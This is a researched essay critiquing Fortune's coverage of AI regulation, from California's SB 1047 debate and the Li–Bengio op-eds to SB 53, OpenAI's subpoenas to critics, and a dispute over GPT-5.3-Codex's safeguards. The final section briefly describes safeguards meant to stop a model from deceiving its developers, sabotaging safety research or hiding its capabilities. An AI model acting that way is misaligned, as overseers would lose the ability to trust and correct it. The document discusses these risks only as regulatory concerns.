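# Fortune's reporting on AI regulation, from California's SB 1047 to 2026

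## What was SB 1047, and how did Fortune report the fight over it?

Fortune is an American business magazine whose reporters have followed the fights over AI law since 2024. That year California legislators debated SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) traced the AI companies' spending on American elections back to SB 1047. In *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, Pho (2026) reported for the San Francisco news site Mission Local that Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026 as the favourite of the AI-safety movement.

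### Fortune's AI coverage

Fortune staff wrote four of the magazine's five main news stories on the bill. Sharon Goldman, an AI reporter, wrote the long feature that opened the coverage, and Jenn Brice wrote an explainer and the story on the veto. Jeremy Kahn, the magazine's AI editor, and Beatrice Nolan have also written on regulation. Goldman and Kahn both write for Eye on AI, Fortune's flagship AI newsletter, which combines news with the writer's opinions. In a typical issue from August 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) responded to the jibe about motor-vehicle licensing offices by writing in the headline that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules.

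Fortune also republishes agency copy, and the byline is the only obvious sign of it. The agency's name follows the reporters' names, as in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), where "The Associated Press" comes last. The wording used to describe a company in Fortune may therefore be Bloomberg's or the AP's. Outside authors write Fortune's commentary pieces, which it labels as not necessarily reflecting its own views. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Yoshua Bengio used such pieces to argue opposite sides of SB 1047.

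### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to what it called "covered models". In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes an earlier version with no cost test. That version covered any model trained with computing power above a threshold, and any model likely to perform as well as one above it.

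Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol". Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep the results. The developer could not release a model that still posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; or other harms of similar gravity. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the bill protected employees who reported dangers to the state.

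Much of the later argument depended on which version of the bill a person had in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in June. Wiener amended it heavily in mid-August, and Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill.

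| Provision | June 2024 | Final text, late August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; fine-tuned versions (models given further training) from 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, but fine-tuning counts only if it also costs over $10 million |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Required |
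| Outside audits | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 |
| Yearly declaration | Certification to a new state office, under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the attorney general, without the perjury clause |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency takes over its main tasks, with a nine-member board |
| Penalties for developers | Up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour; 30% for repeat violations | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

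The attorney general's power to sue narrowed in August. Penalties now required harm or imminent danger, but the state could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. Calvin thought an injunction would be hard to get, because California courts grant them only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The AI developer Anthropic still thought the state could overreach.

### The "Jets vs. Sharks" feature

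By mid-July 2024, the Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly had yet to vote. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, published on 15 July, Goldman (2024) built her feature around Wiener's comparison of the dispute to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs of *West Side Story*. AI safety experts were on one side and some of the best-known venture capitalists in technology were on the other. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had published an open letter predicting that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", meaning work on models that anyone may download and modify. Wiener responded with a public letter against the "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" of a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that Wiener's intentions were laudable but that the bill would miss its goals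 and hinder innovation.

Goldman explained a few of the objections in enough detail for a reader to weigh them. Critics complained that the bill regulated models rather than their uses, which left developers unsure how to comply and afraid of liability for what customers might do with a model. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, liked the aim of making developers accountable but thought the drafters had misunderstood who trains models. He said that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers train them too, as well as large companies, and that their models help scientists and regulators understand the technology.

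Goldman also reported opponents' claims that the bill would crush start-ups, hand power to a few rich companies and let China take the lead, but the feature gave no evidence for or against them. She mentioned the $100 million threshold in the same article without connecting it to the claim about start-ups. The threshold would have exempted nearly all start-ups from the bill's direct duties. It does not answer a16z's point about a "downstream chilling effect", since a small company may depend on open models from a large one, and the large one might release fewer of them. That version of the argument is the one worth testing, but the article did not spell it out.

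An obvious way to check the claims about the bill was to read what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June, when it complained of widespread "misconception" and answered several claims directly. The committee wrote that the bill created no licensing regime and that developers needed to be able to shut down only models under their own control, so models downloaded by open-source users would not need a kill switch. The committee was hardly neutral, having just amended the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", but it was a better authority on the bill's text than either side.

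Daniel Jeffries, the chief executive of an AI start-up, complained to Goldman that regulators "could move the threshold up or down". He was partly right. According to the analysis, a state office could change the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million floor.

Wiener's own claims needed checking too, but Fortune did not check what he said about when the state could sue. In a letter Goldman quoted, Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The July bill was harsher. The June analysis already listed injunctions and damages for an imminent threat to public safety, and civil penalties that did not depend on any harm. Eight days after the feature, Anthropic (2024) objected in a letter to the legislature that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual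 harm has occurred". The August amendments brought the bill closer to Wiener's description, though an imminent threat was still enough for a penalty.

Goldman acknowledged that the image of two gangs hid the seriousness of the issues. Her interviews support this point better than her headline does. Jernite shared the bill's purpose but disputed its drafting. Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, said SB 1047 was not a "sensible" proposal but wanted a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Jeffries wanted laws on autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams. Nobody Goldman interviewed argued for having no rules. They disagreed about whether the law should attach duties to a model or to its uses, and how far the state should act before harm occurs. The gang image does fit the open letters and Garry Tan of Y Combinator, who dismissed a list of the bill's supporters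 with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with existential risk, as "EA just doing EA things".

### From the explainer to the veto

Fortune returned to the bill on 26 August, in the last week of the session, with the explainer *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). It is the most useful of the five stories for a newcomer because Brice explained the provisions before the dispute. Responding to the warning that companies would leave California, Wiener told her that the bill would apply to any developer that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. Brice also reported that eight members of Congress had asked Newsom for a veto. She quoted Nancy Pelosi calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and noted that Wiener wanted Pelosi's seat.

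Brice made one serious mistake, writing that the attorney general could seek up to $50,000 for a first violation and a further $100,000 for later ones. In the legislature's final text, those sums apply to auditors and to operators of large computing clusters. The maximum for a developer was 10% of the cost of the training compute. For a model above the $100 million threshold, that is at least $10 million, or 200 times the $50,000 Brice reported. The percentages were already in the April and June analyses. Readers of the explainer would have thought the bill far milder than it was and had trouble seeing why the industry fought it so hard.

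Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, endorsed the bill on the day the explainer appeared, and Fortune ran a story about it the next morning. Musk called the decision "a tough call" and said that California should probably pass the bill. In *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, Hetzner (2024) noted that the law would probably affect Musk's own company, and that Musk had twice sued OpenAI, which he helped to found. Hetzner also cited Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had told Fortune in an interview that nearly half of OpenAI's AI governance staff had decided to leave. Hetzner was less careful when he introduced SB 1047 as the first attempt to codify AI rules anywhere in the United States, since Brice had written a day earlier that California alone was considering dozens of AI bills. Her narrower claim, that it would be the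 first to require safety tests of large models, is easier to defend. Hetzner also included his own opinion in the news story, writing that regulating technology "can be a fool's errand".

On 28 August Fortune ran a Bloomberg report, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024), which gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes a day later by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, so opposition in that chamber had grown from one vote to nine since May. Ghaffary also reported, as Fortune's staff stories did not, that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. She described the audits imprecisely as third-party testing of the models, when the auditors were to check whether the developer complied with the law.

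Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Newsom found the bill too broad because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk settings, and he announced a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li to advise on it. Brice pointed out that Li had opposed SB 1047 and had a start-up with $230 million in funding.

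The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reported that Newsom also thought the bill was too narrow. It covered only large, expensive models and ignored smaller, specialised ones, so it could give the public a "false sense of security". Together, the two complaints amount to an argument that regulation should not depend on a model's size. "Too broad" on its own sounds like the industry's argument about burdens, and Rogelberg still summed up the veto in those terms in 2026.

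Brice also cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill, but she didn't give the question wording, sample size or sponsor. Few people outside the industry probably knew what was in the bill, so their answers would have depended heavily on how the pollsters described it. The figure is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond general support for AI safety rules.

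### Where Fortune placed the AI labs

Fortune reported OpenAI's position more clearly than that of any other large developer. In July Goldman mentioned only that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and that many people suspected his motives. They feared regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they bind. By late August OpenAI openly opposed the bill, and Brice reported its two reasons, that regulation belonged to the federal government and that companies would leave the state. Fortune did not return to the suspicion about capture, although OpenAI's opposition to an actual bill counts against the simplest form of it.

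Fortune reported little about Meta's and Google's positions on the bill. Hetzner reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, but none of the five stories gives a position for Meta as a company. The Los Angeles Times named Meta among the opponents. Fortune described Google as a developer that would have to comply and that had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. For xAI, Fortune had only Musk's personal post.

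Fortune had the most trouble reporting the position of Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded lab. In July Goldman wrote that the company had "stepped back from supporting the bill", perhaps because it feared limits on its own work. Her evidence was a podcast in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called such regulation premature. But she cited no earlier support from Anthropic, and the motive was her guess. Anthropic stated its position more precisely in its letter of 23 July, under the heading "Support if Amended". It did not support the current text but promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of Anthropic's proposed changes. If the legislature made only some, the company "may or may not" support the result. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should require companies to publish safety frameworks and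 hold them liable after a catastrophe, without prescribing what the frameworks contained. Companies have an interest in lighter rules, so the letter cannot settle whether Goldman guessed right.

The legislature gave Anthropic about half of what it wanted. It dropped the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and a rule on uniform pricing. It kept the requirement that computing providers identify their customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was "not certain of this". It listed its remaining worries and did not ask him to sign.

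Fortune described that letter four times. Brice's explainer was the best of the four because it reported both the favourable judgement and the worries. Two days later, the Bloomberg story said that Anthropic had "cautiously supported" the bill. In her veto story, Brice wrote that the company had "declined to explicitly support or oppose" it, which is formally correct but omits the judgement on costs and benefits that she had reported a month earlier. In June 2026, Rogelberg's account of the election spending, which presented Anthropic as the pro-regulation company opposed to OpenAI, described the letter as "tentative support". That phrase is defensible but overstates Anthropic's support for the bill. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's narrower law of 2025, it described SB 1047 as an effort "plagued" by prescriptive technical mandates.

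## What part did Fortune's opinion pages play in the SB 1047 fight?

In August 2024, while the Assembly was still considering SB 1047, Fortune published a commentary piece on each side. Li, who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, attacked the bill on 6 August in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, replied on 15 August in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), calling the bill a "light touch" first step. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also answered Li in an open letter in his newsletter.

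Li argued that the bill would make the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, and that its "kill switch" would scare programmers away from open-source code. She also said that it would harm academic research, that its size threshold was arbitrary, and that it ignored bias and deepfakes. She said she favoured AI legislation in general and offered to work with Senator Wiener on a better bill.

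Li and Bengio were writing about the same version of the bill. The 3 July version remained current until 19 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). An opponents' review, Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, found that the July revision set the $100 million threshold but "does little else". The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is therefore still a fair guide to what the bill required when both pieces appeared.

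### Liability for other people's misuse

Li wrote that "in the event of misuse" the bill would hold liable both the person responsible and the model's original developer, and that no developer could predict every use of a model. Marcus replied that the bill didn't require such predictions, only reasonable safeguards against critical harms such as mass casualties. He was right about the scope. The state could sue a developer for neglecting its own duties, but a customer's misuse alone did not count as neglect. Li mentioned neither the focus on critical harms nor the reasonable-safeguards standard, so her readers could easily have thought that developers would be liable for any misuse. She also missed a stronger complaint that Anthropic had made in July. Until the August amendments, the bill would have let the state seek large penalties for a violation that had harmed nobody.

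Li's worry is most justified for modified models. A developer's duties extended to "derivatives" of its model, including copies that others had fine-tuned with too little computing power to count as developers themselves. The original developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place against what such a copy might do, which is demanding when anyone can download the model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly criticised the bill's opponents, noted that determined people could strip the safeguards from current open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions. Existing negligence law might lead to the same result, so the bill's additional effect is hard to estimate.

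Bengio acknowledged the burden, writing that for open models much more advanced than today's, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". His example was an open-source model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could recall the model. The main disagreement between the two pieces, which the bill's text can't settle, was over restraining open releases. Li considered such restraint harmful. Bengio thought that for the most dangerous models it was part of the bill's purpose, and that a democratic process should set the limits rather than the most reckless company.

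The August amendments left some uncertainty about modified models. The final text, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. But its definition of a derivative covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this definition left out the cheaper fine-tuning that most people do, yet other clauses still required developers to test for the risks of later modification. The inconsistency was probably a drafting error, which the courts would have had to resolve.

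### The kill switch

According to Li, the bill required "all models over a certain threshold" to include a mechanism for shutting them down at any time. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if they feared the programs they downloaded would be deleted. Bengio answered that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, and that legislators had designed this exception for open-source developers. Marcus read the bill the same way as Bengio.

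The text in early August was less clear than either side made it sound. The Assembly committee had reassured open-source users, but its June analysis defined a full shutdown as stopping either "a covered model", with no requirement that the developer control it, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, which suggests that legislators meant to exempt copies on other people's computers. Brookings judged it "ambiguous" whether Li had misrepresented the bill on this point. The legislature then added "controlled by a developer" to the first phrase. Bengio was right about the intention and the final bill, but he treated the question as settled when the wording on the day he published still left it open.

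Li's fear that models could be deleted also had some basis. The June version allowed the attorney general to ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights, the numbers that training produces. But the order would have bound the person who broke the law, and it could not have erased a file from a student's computer. The more realistic danger was that a company unsure whether it could comply would decide not to publish its model, and even that would have affected only models above the threshold. Li credited open source with innovations from GPS to the internet and predicted that the kill switch would "devastate" it. That prediction goes well beyond any reading of the bill's text.

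### The threshold, academia and deepfakes

Li said the bill covered models that used a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million to train. For newly trained models this was wrong, because both conditions had to hold. Under Li's version, a small laboratory could one day cross the computing threshold as computing got cheaper, and Brookings explains that legislators added the price condition to prevent this. Her "or" was more accurate for fine-tuned versions of covered models, which had no minimum cost until the amendments later that month.

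Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold. She argued that they would cross it if public investment in AI grew, but to do so a university would have to spend over $100 million on computing for a single model. Her better argument was that students and researchers study open models that companies release. Bengio replied that the bill would spare start-ups and smaller companies, without mentioning universities. Marcus pointed out that a company able to afford such a model is hardly "little tech". Neither Bengio nor Marcus addressed researchers' dependence on companies' models, and nobody in the exchange estimated how many models companies would hold back.

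Li also called for more public investment in AI without mentioning that the bill included CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. The cluster might have helped academics, though the final text made it depend on money from a later budget.

Li was right that the bill did not deal with bias or deepfakes, and neither Bengio nor Marcus contested this. But the objection is weak, because California could pass separate laws on those harms, and Newsom signed several on deepfakes that September. Marcus complained that she had proposed nothing to reduce the risk of mass casualties.

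Bengio's piece also has a weak spot, in how it treats self-assessment. He praised the bill because it "relies on model developers to make self-assessments of risk", and in the next paragraph wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". Under the version of the bill he was defending, outside audits would have begun only in 2028. Until then, developers would largely have assessed their own risks, although they would have had legal duties and answered to a state office.

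### How opponents used Li's piece

The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill since at least June, and Li gave it a respected scientist to quote. On 7 August, the day an Assembly committee was due to consider the bill, the Chamber published a post built on her arguments, *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, taking the nickname from Fortune's headline. The Chamber slightly softened her claim about a kill switch, writing that the bill mandated one "in certain cases". Its own summary of the bill was less careful and described a "positive safety determination" before training, which does not appear in the Assembly committee's June summary of the requirements. CalChamber (2024) cited Li again on 9 August.

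The eight California Democrats in Congress who wanted a veto wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes their objection that developers cannot "completely control what end users do with their products", which resembles Li's first complaint. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported that the letter cited Li's piece prominently. But when two of the signatories, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the Assembly speaker four days later, they attributed their view to years of work on AI policy and the expert staff of the House science committee, and did not mention Li. Like Li, they feared that developers would keep powerful models closed. They also made a subtler argument than hers about small firms, that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies might shape the rules to protect their power.

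Pelosi's statement followed the congressional letter. According to Lovely, she described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher" and cited the Fortune piece. The copy of the statement on Longterm Wiki shows that she also pointed to Zoe Lofgren's position on the science committee. Bengio's reply reached specialist readers through articles such as Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, which quoted it for a privacy professionals' association. There is no comparable sign that politicians used it.

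Li's piece was clearly useful to opponents, but it is unclear whether it influenced Newsom. An account from his staff would be good evidence, as would a sign that he was inclined to sign the bill before he read Li's piece. His stated reasons only partly overlap with Li's. In the passages quoted in *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, he also objected to regulation by model size, but he complained that the bill left out smaller models, while Li worried that it would extend too far into them.

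Li also had other ways to reach Newsom. She had interviewed him on stage earlier that year, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), which called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year". It cited his long record of protecting the technology industry, the state's dependence on the industry's taxes, and the donors he would need for a presidential campaign. In *A victory for innovation and open source*, Andrew Ng, another opponent of the bill, thanked Li and her Stanford institute for having "connected with politicians". Newsom's choice of Li to help lead his advisory group shows that he valued her judgement, but not that he learned her views from Fortune.

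### What Fortune told readers about the two authors

Li's piece does not mention World Labs, the AI start-up she had founded, or its investors. Fortune introduced her only as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI". After the veto, Lovely objected in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, that neither Fortune nor the congressional statements mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her billion-dollar company. In The Guardian he went further, accusing Li of having "parroted" the firm's misleading talking points. He added that a partner at the firm had been the first to publish the letter from the eight members of Congress.

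The complaint about disclosure is fair. World Labs probably had little to fear from the bill directly, since one model above the threshold would have used up more than $100 million of the $230 million it had raised. Its investor's interest was larger and more obvious, and Fortune had reported on that firm's part in the fight three weeks before it published Li's piece. A sentence under the piece would have let readers judge for themselves. World Labs's low profile may help to explain the omission, but it also made disclosure more valuable. As late as 11 September, Kohler (2024) wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* only that Li was "reportedly" developing a start-up. What Li told Fortune's editors is not publicly known.

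Lovely's evidence does not show that Li wrote on the investors' behalf. He also calls her kill-switch claim false, which is harsher than the bill's early August text supports. His "nowhere in Fortune" needs qualifying too, because Brice had named World Labs and its funding in her veto story, though not its backers. In December, in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, she described a "winning crusade" against the bill by Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

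When supporters of the bill complained about Li's role in Newsom's advisory group, she replied that it would be "ironic" to draw up safeguards without the experts who build AI. She said that if start-up founders and academics had a conflict of interest, so did the large technology companies, which had long had the most influence. This is a reasonable defence of her place in the group, but it does not explain why Fortune's readers had not heard about the company in August.

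Fortune disclosed in a note at the foot of Bengio's reply that the office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, had facilitated the piece. The note does not make clear whether the office only put Bengio in touch with the magazine or also helped with the text, and many readers would miss it below the article. Bengio had already endorsed the bill publicly on 7 August in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), so the office was helping a known supporter make his case. Fortune gave readers of Li's piece no similar disclosure about her investors.

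## How did Fortune cover the state laws that followed?

A year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower bill by the same senator. Fortune reported the signing on 30 September 2025 in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025).

### What SB 53 requires

Nolan explained that large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break it. Wiener described the change from SB 1047 as a move from liability to transparency.

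SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. A developer has to follow its own framework but largely decides what goes into it, and the law sets no limit on the risk that a released model may pose. Mission Local pointed out that it also lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and mandatory outside audits. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Under SB 1047, the maximum would have been at least $10 million. Nolan cited Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, on the weakness of SB 53's penalties but did not give the amount.

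Nolan overstated the protection of whistleblowers when she wrote that employees could raise concerns "without risking their careers". In July the bill had covered contractors as well as employees of large developers, according to the California State Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), in the San Francisco Public Press, reported that late amendments then narrowed who qualified. That article appeared three months after Nolan's, but at the time of the signing Winshell had already reported, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Nolan mentioned the lobbying but did not report that it had succeeded.

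Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said the law "risks squeezing out startups" and could lead to fifty different sets of state rules. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the law, called the worry about startups "overblown". He told Fortune that training a model covered by the law costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from most of its requirements.

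Woodside's revenue figure is in the law, but his cost figure is only an estimate of current prices. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 defines a frontier model by computing power alone, at more than 10^26 operations, without SB 1047's $100 million minimum. As computing gets cheaper, a smaller company could therefore come under the lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Those duties are modest, and Woodside made the stronger argument about start-ups, though he did not answer McCune's complaint about fifty sets of rules. Nolan still handled the objection better than Goldman had in 2024, because she reported the thresholds alongside it.

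Nolan did not mention that Fei-Fei Li had changed sides. Her commentary piece had been very useful to opponents of SB 1047, but she joined the other leaders of Newsom's advisory group in welcoming SB 53. Their statement appears in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The announcement also states that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California, a figure Nolan used to argue that the law would have global reach. The figure is weak support for that argument, since few of the 50 train frontier models.

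New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Alex Bores, a state Assembly member who ran for Congress in 2026, co-sponsored it. Like SB 53, it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases. Illinois has since passed a similar law. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring both laws, although New York's bill was already well advanced when Newsom signed SB 53.

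### The subpoenas to Encode

On 10 October 2025 Nathan Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics, and Fortune covered the accusation the same day in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Calvin, who had summarised the SB 1047 amendments in 2024, was by then general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three full-time employees that had co-sponsored SB 53. Encode had also filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his legal battle with OpenAI over its original non-profit mission. In August a sheriff's deputy had brought Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

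Goldman credited the San Francisco Standard, which had reported the subpoenas in September. The Standard found that OpenAI seemed to suspect Musk and other billionaires of funding its critics, though the company offered little evidence. Calvin told Goldman that reporters had given SB 53 too little attention in earlier coverage. He said OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about the bill while legislators were still debating it.

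OpenAI referred Fortune to a post by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its own funding, which raised "legitimate questions", and that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information. This is a reasonable explanation for asking who funded Encode, but a less convincing one for requesting messages about a state bill. OpenAI could argue that the messages might show Musk paying for Encode's lobbying, but a question about donors would have been more direct. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and that OpenAI had not replied since Encode refused to hand over any documents.

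Kwon also posted an excerpt that he said contained every request for documents. Goldman mentioned the excerpt but did not say whether it included the request about SB 53. Looking for that request in the excerpt would have been the quickest way to check Calvin's main claim.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, had also received a subpoena. He said OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. This supports Calvin's charge that OpenAI was targeting critics in general, but it gives less support to the idea that SB 53 was the main target, since Johnston's subpoena was about the restructuring.

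Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He agreed with part of Kwon's case, writing that Musk was "certainly out to get us". His comments are good evidence of unease inside OpenAI, but Goldman did not report that he knew why the company's lawyers had sent the subpoenas.

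Calvin's other accusation, that OpenAI tried to weaken SB 53, is easier to check. On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane did not name SB 53, but he referred to requirements "being contemplated in California". OpenAI would probably have qualified at once, because it had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to letting a federal centre test its models.

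Calvin was therefore right that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI from much of the law. The effect would have depended on how a company qualified for the exemption. The EU code imposes similar duties, as Gallagher notes. But under Lehane's proposal, a federal testing agreement would have been enough by itself, even though such an agreement need not require a company to publish a framework or report incidents to California. Lehane argued that federal bodies, unlike states, can run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. That may be true, but SB 53 mainly requires documents and reports from companies.

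OpenAI (2025) published the letter on its own website on 12 August. Goldman wrote that a former AI policy researcher had shared it on X in early September, which makes it sound like a leak. Some of the company's critics doubted that its appeal for harmony between governments was sincere. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Brundage suspected that the real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". After the signing, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin cited that post as one of his reasons for speaking out.

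### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman saying it was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety framework. Days later, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Fortune reported the allegation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

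The Midas Project said that a high cybersecurity risk rating alone triggered these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

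The timing of that clarification counts against OpenAI. As Johnston pointed out, SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so OpenAI could have rewritten the passage before the release. OpenAI's position is also weak because the company has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

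Calvin found nothing ambiguous in the framework. Neither did the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, according to Gallagher. They are informed readers but also frequent critics of the AI companies, and no court or regulator has ruled on the wording. If the wording is ambiguous, the state would have trouble proving a violation.

SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance, an issue that Nolan mentioned but did not pursue. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating the associated safeguards", but Gallagher observed that on page 29 the company acknowledged that its measures might seem to fall short of the framework. Altman had also overstated the rating, and Fortune repeated his version in both articles. According to the introduction, OpenAI was treating the model as high-risk without "definitive evidence" that it had reached the threshold.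 Altman's version makes the model sound more dangerous than OpenAI had established, but the difference does not excuse the company, because it had chosen to apply the rating.

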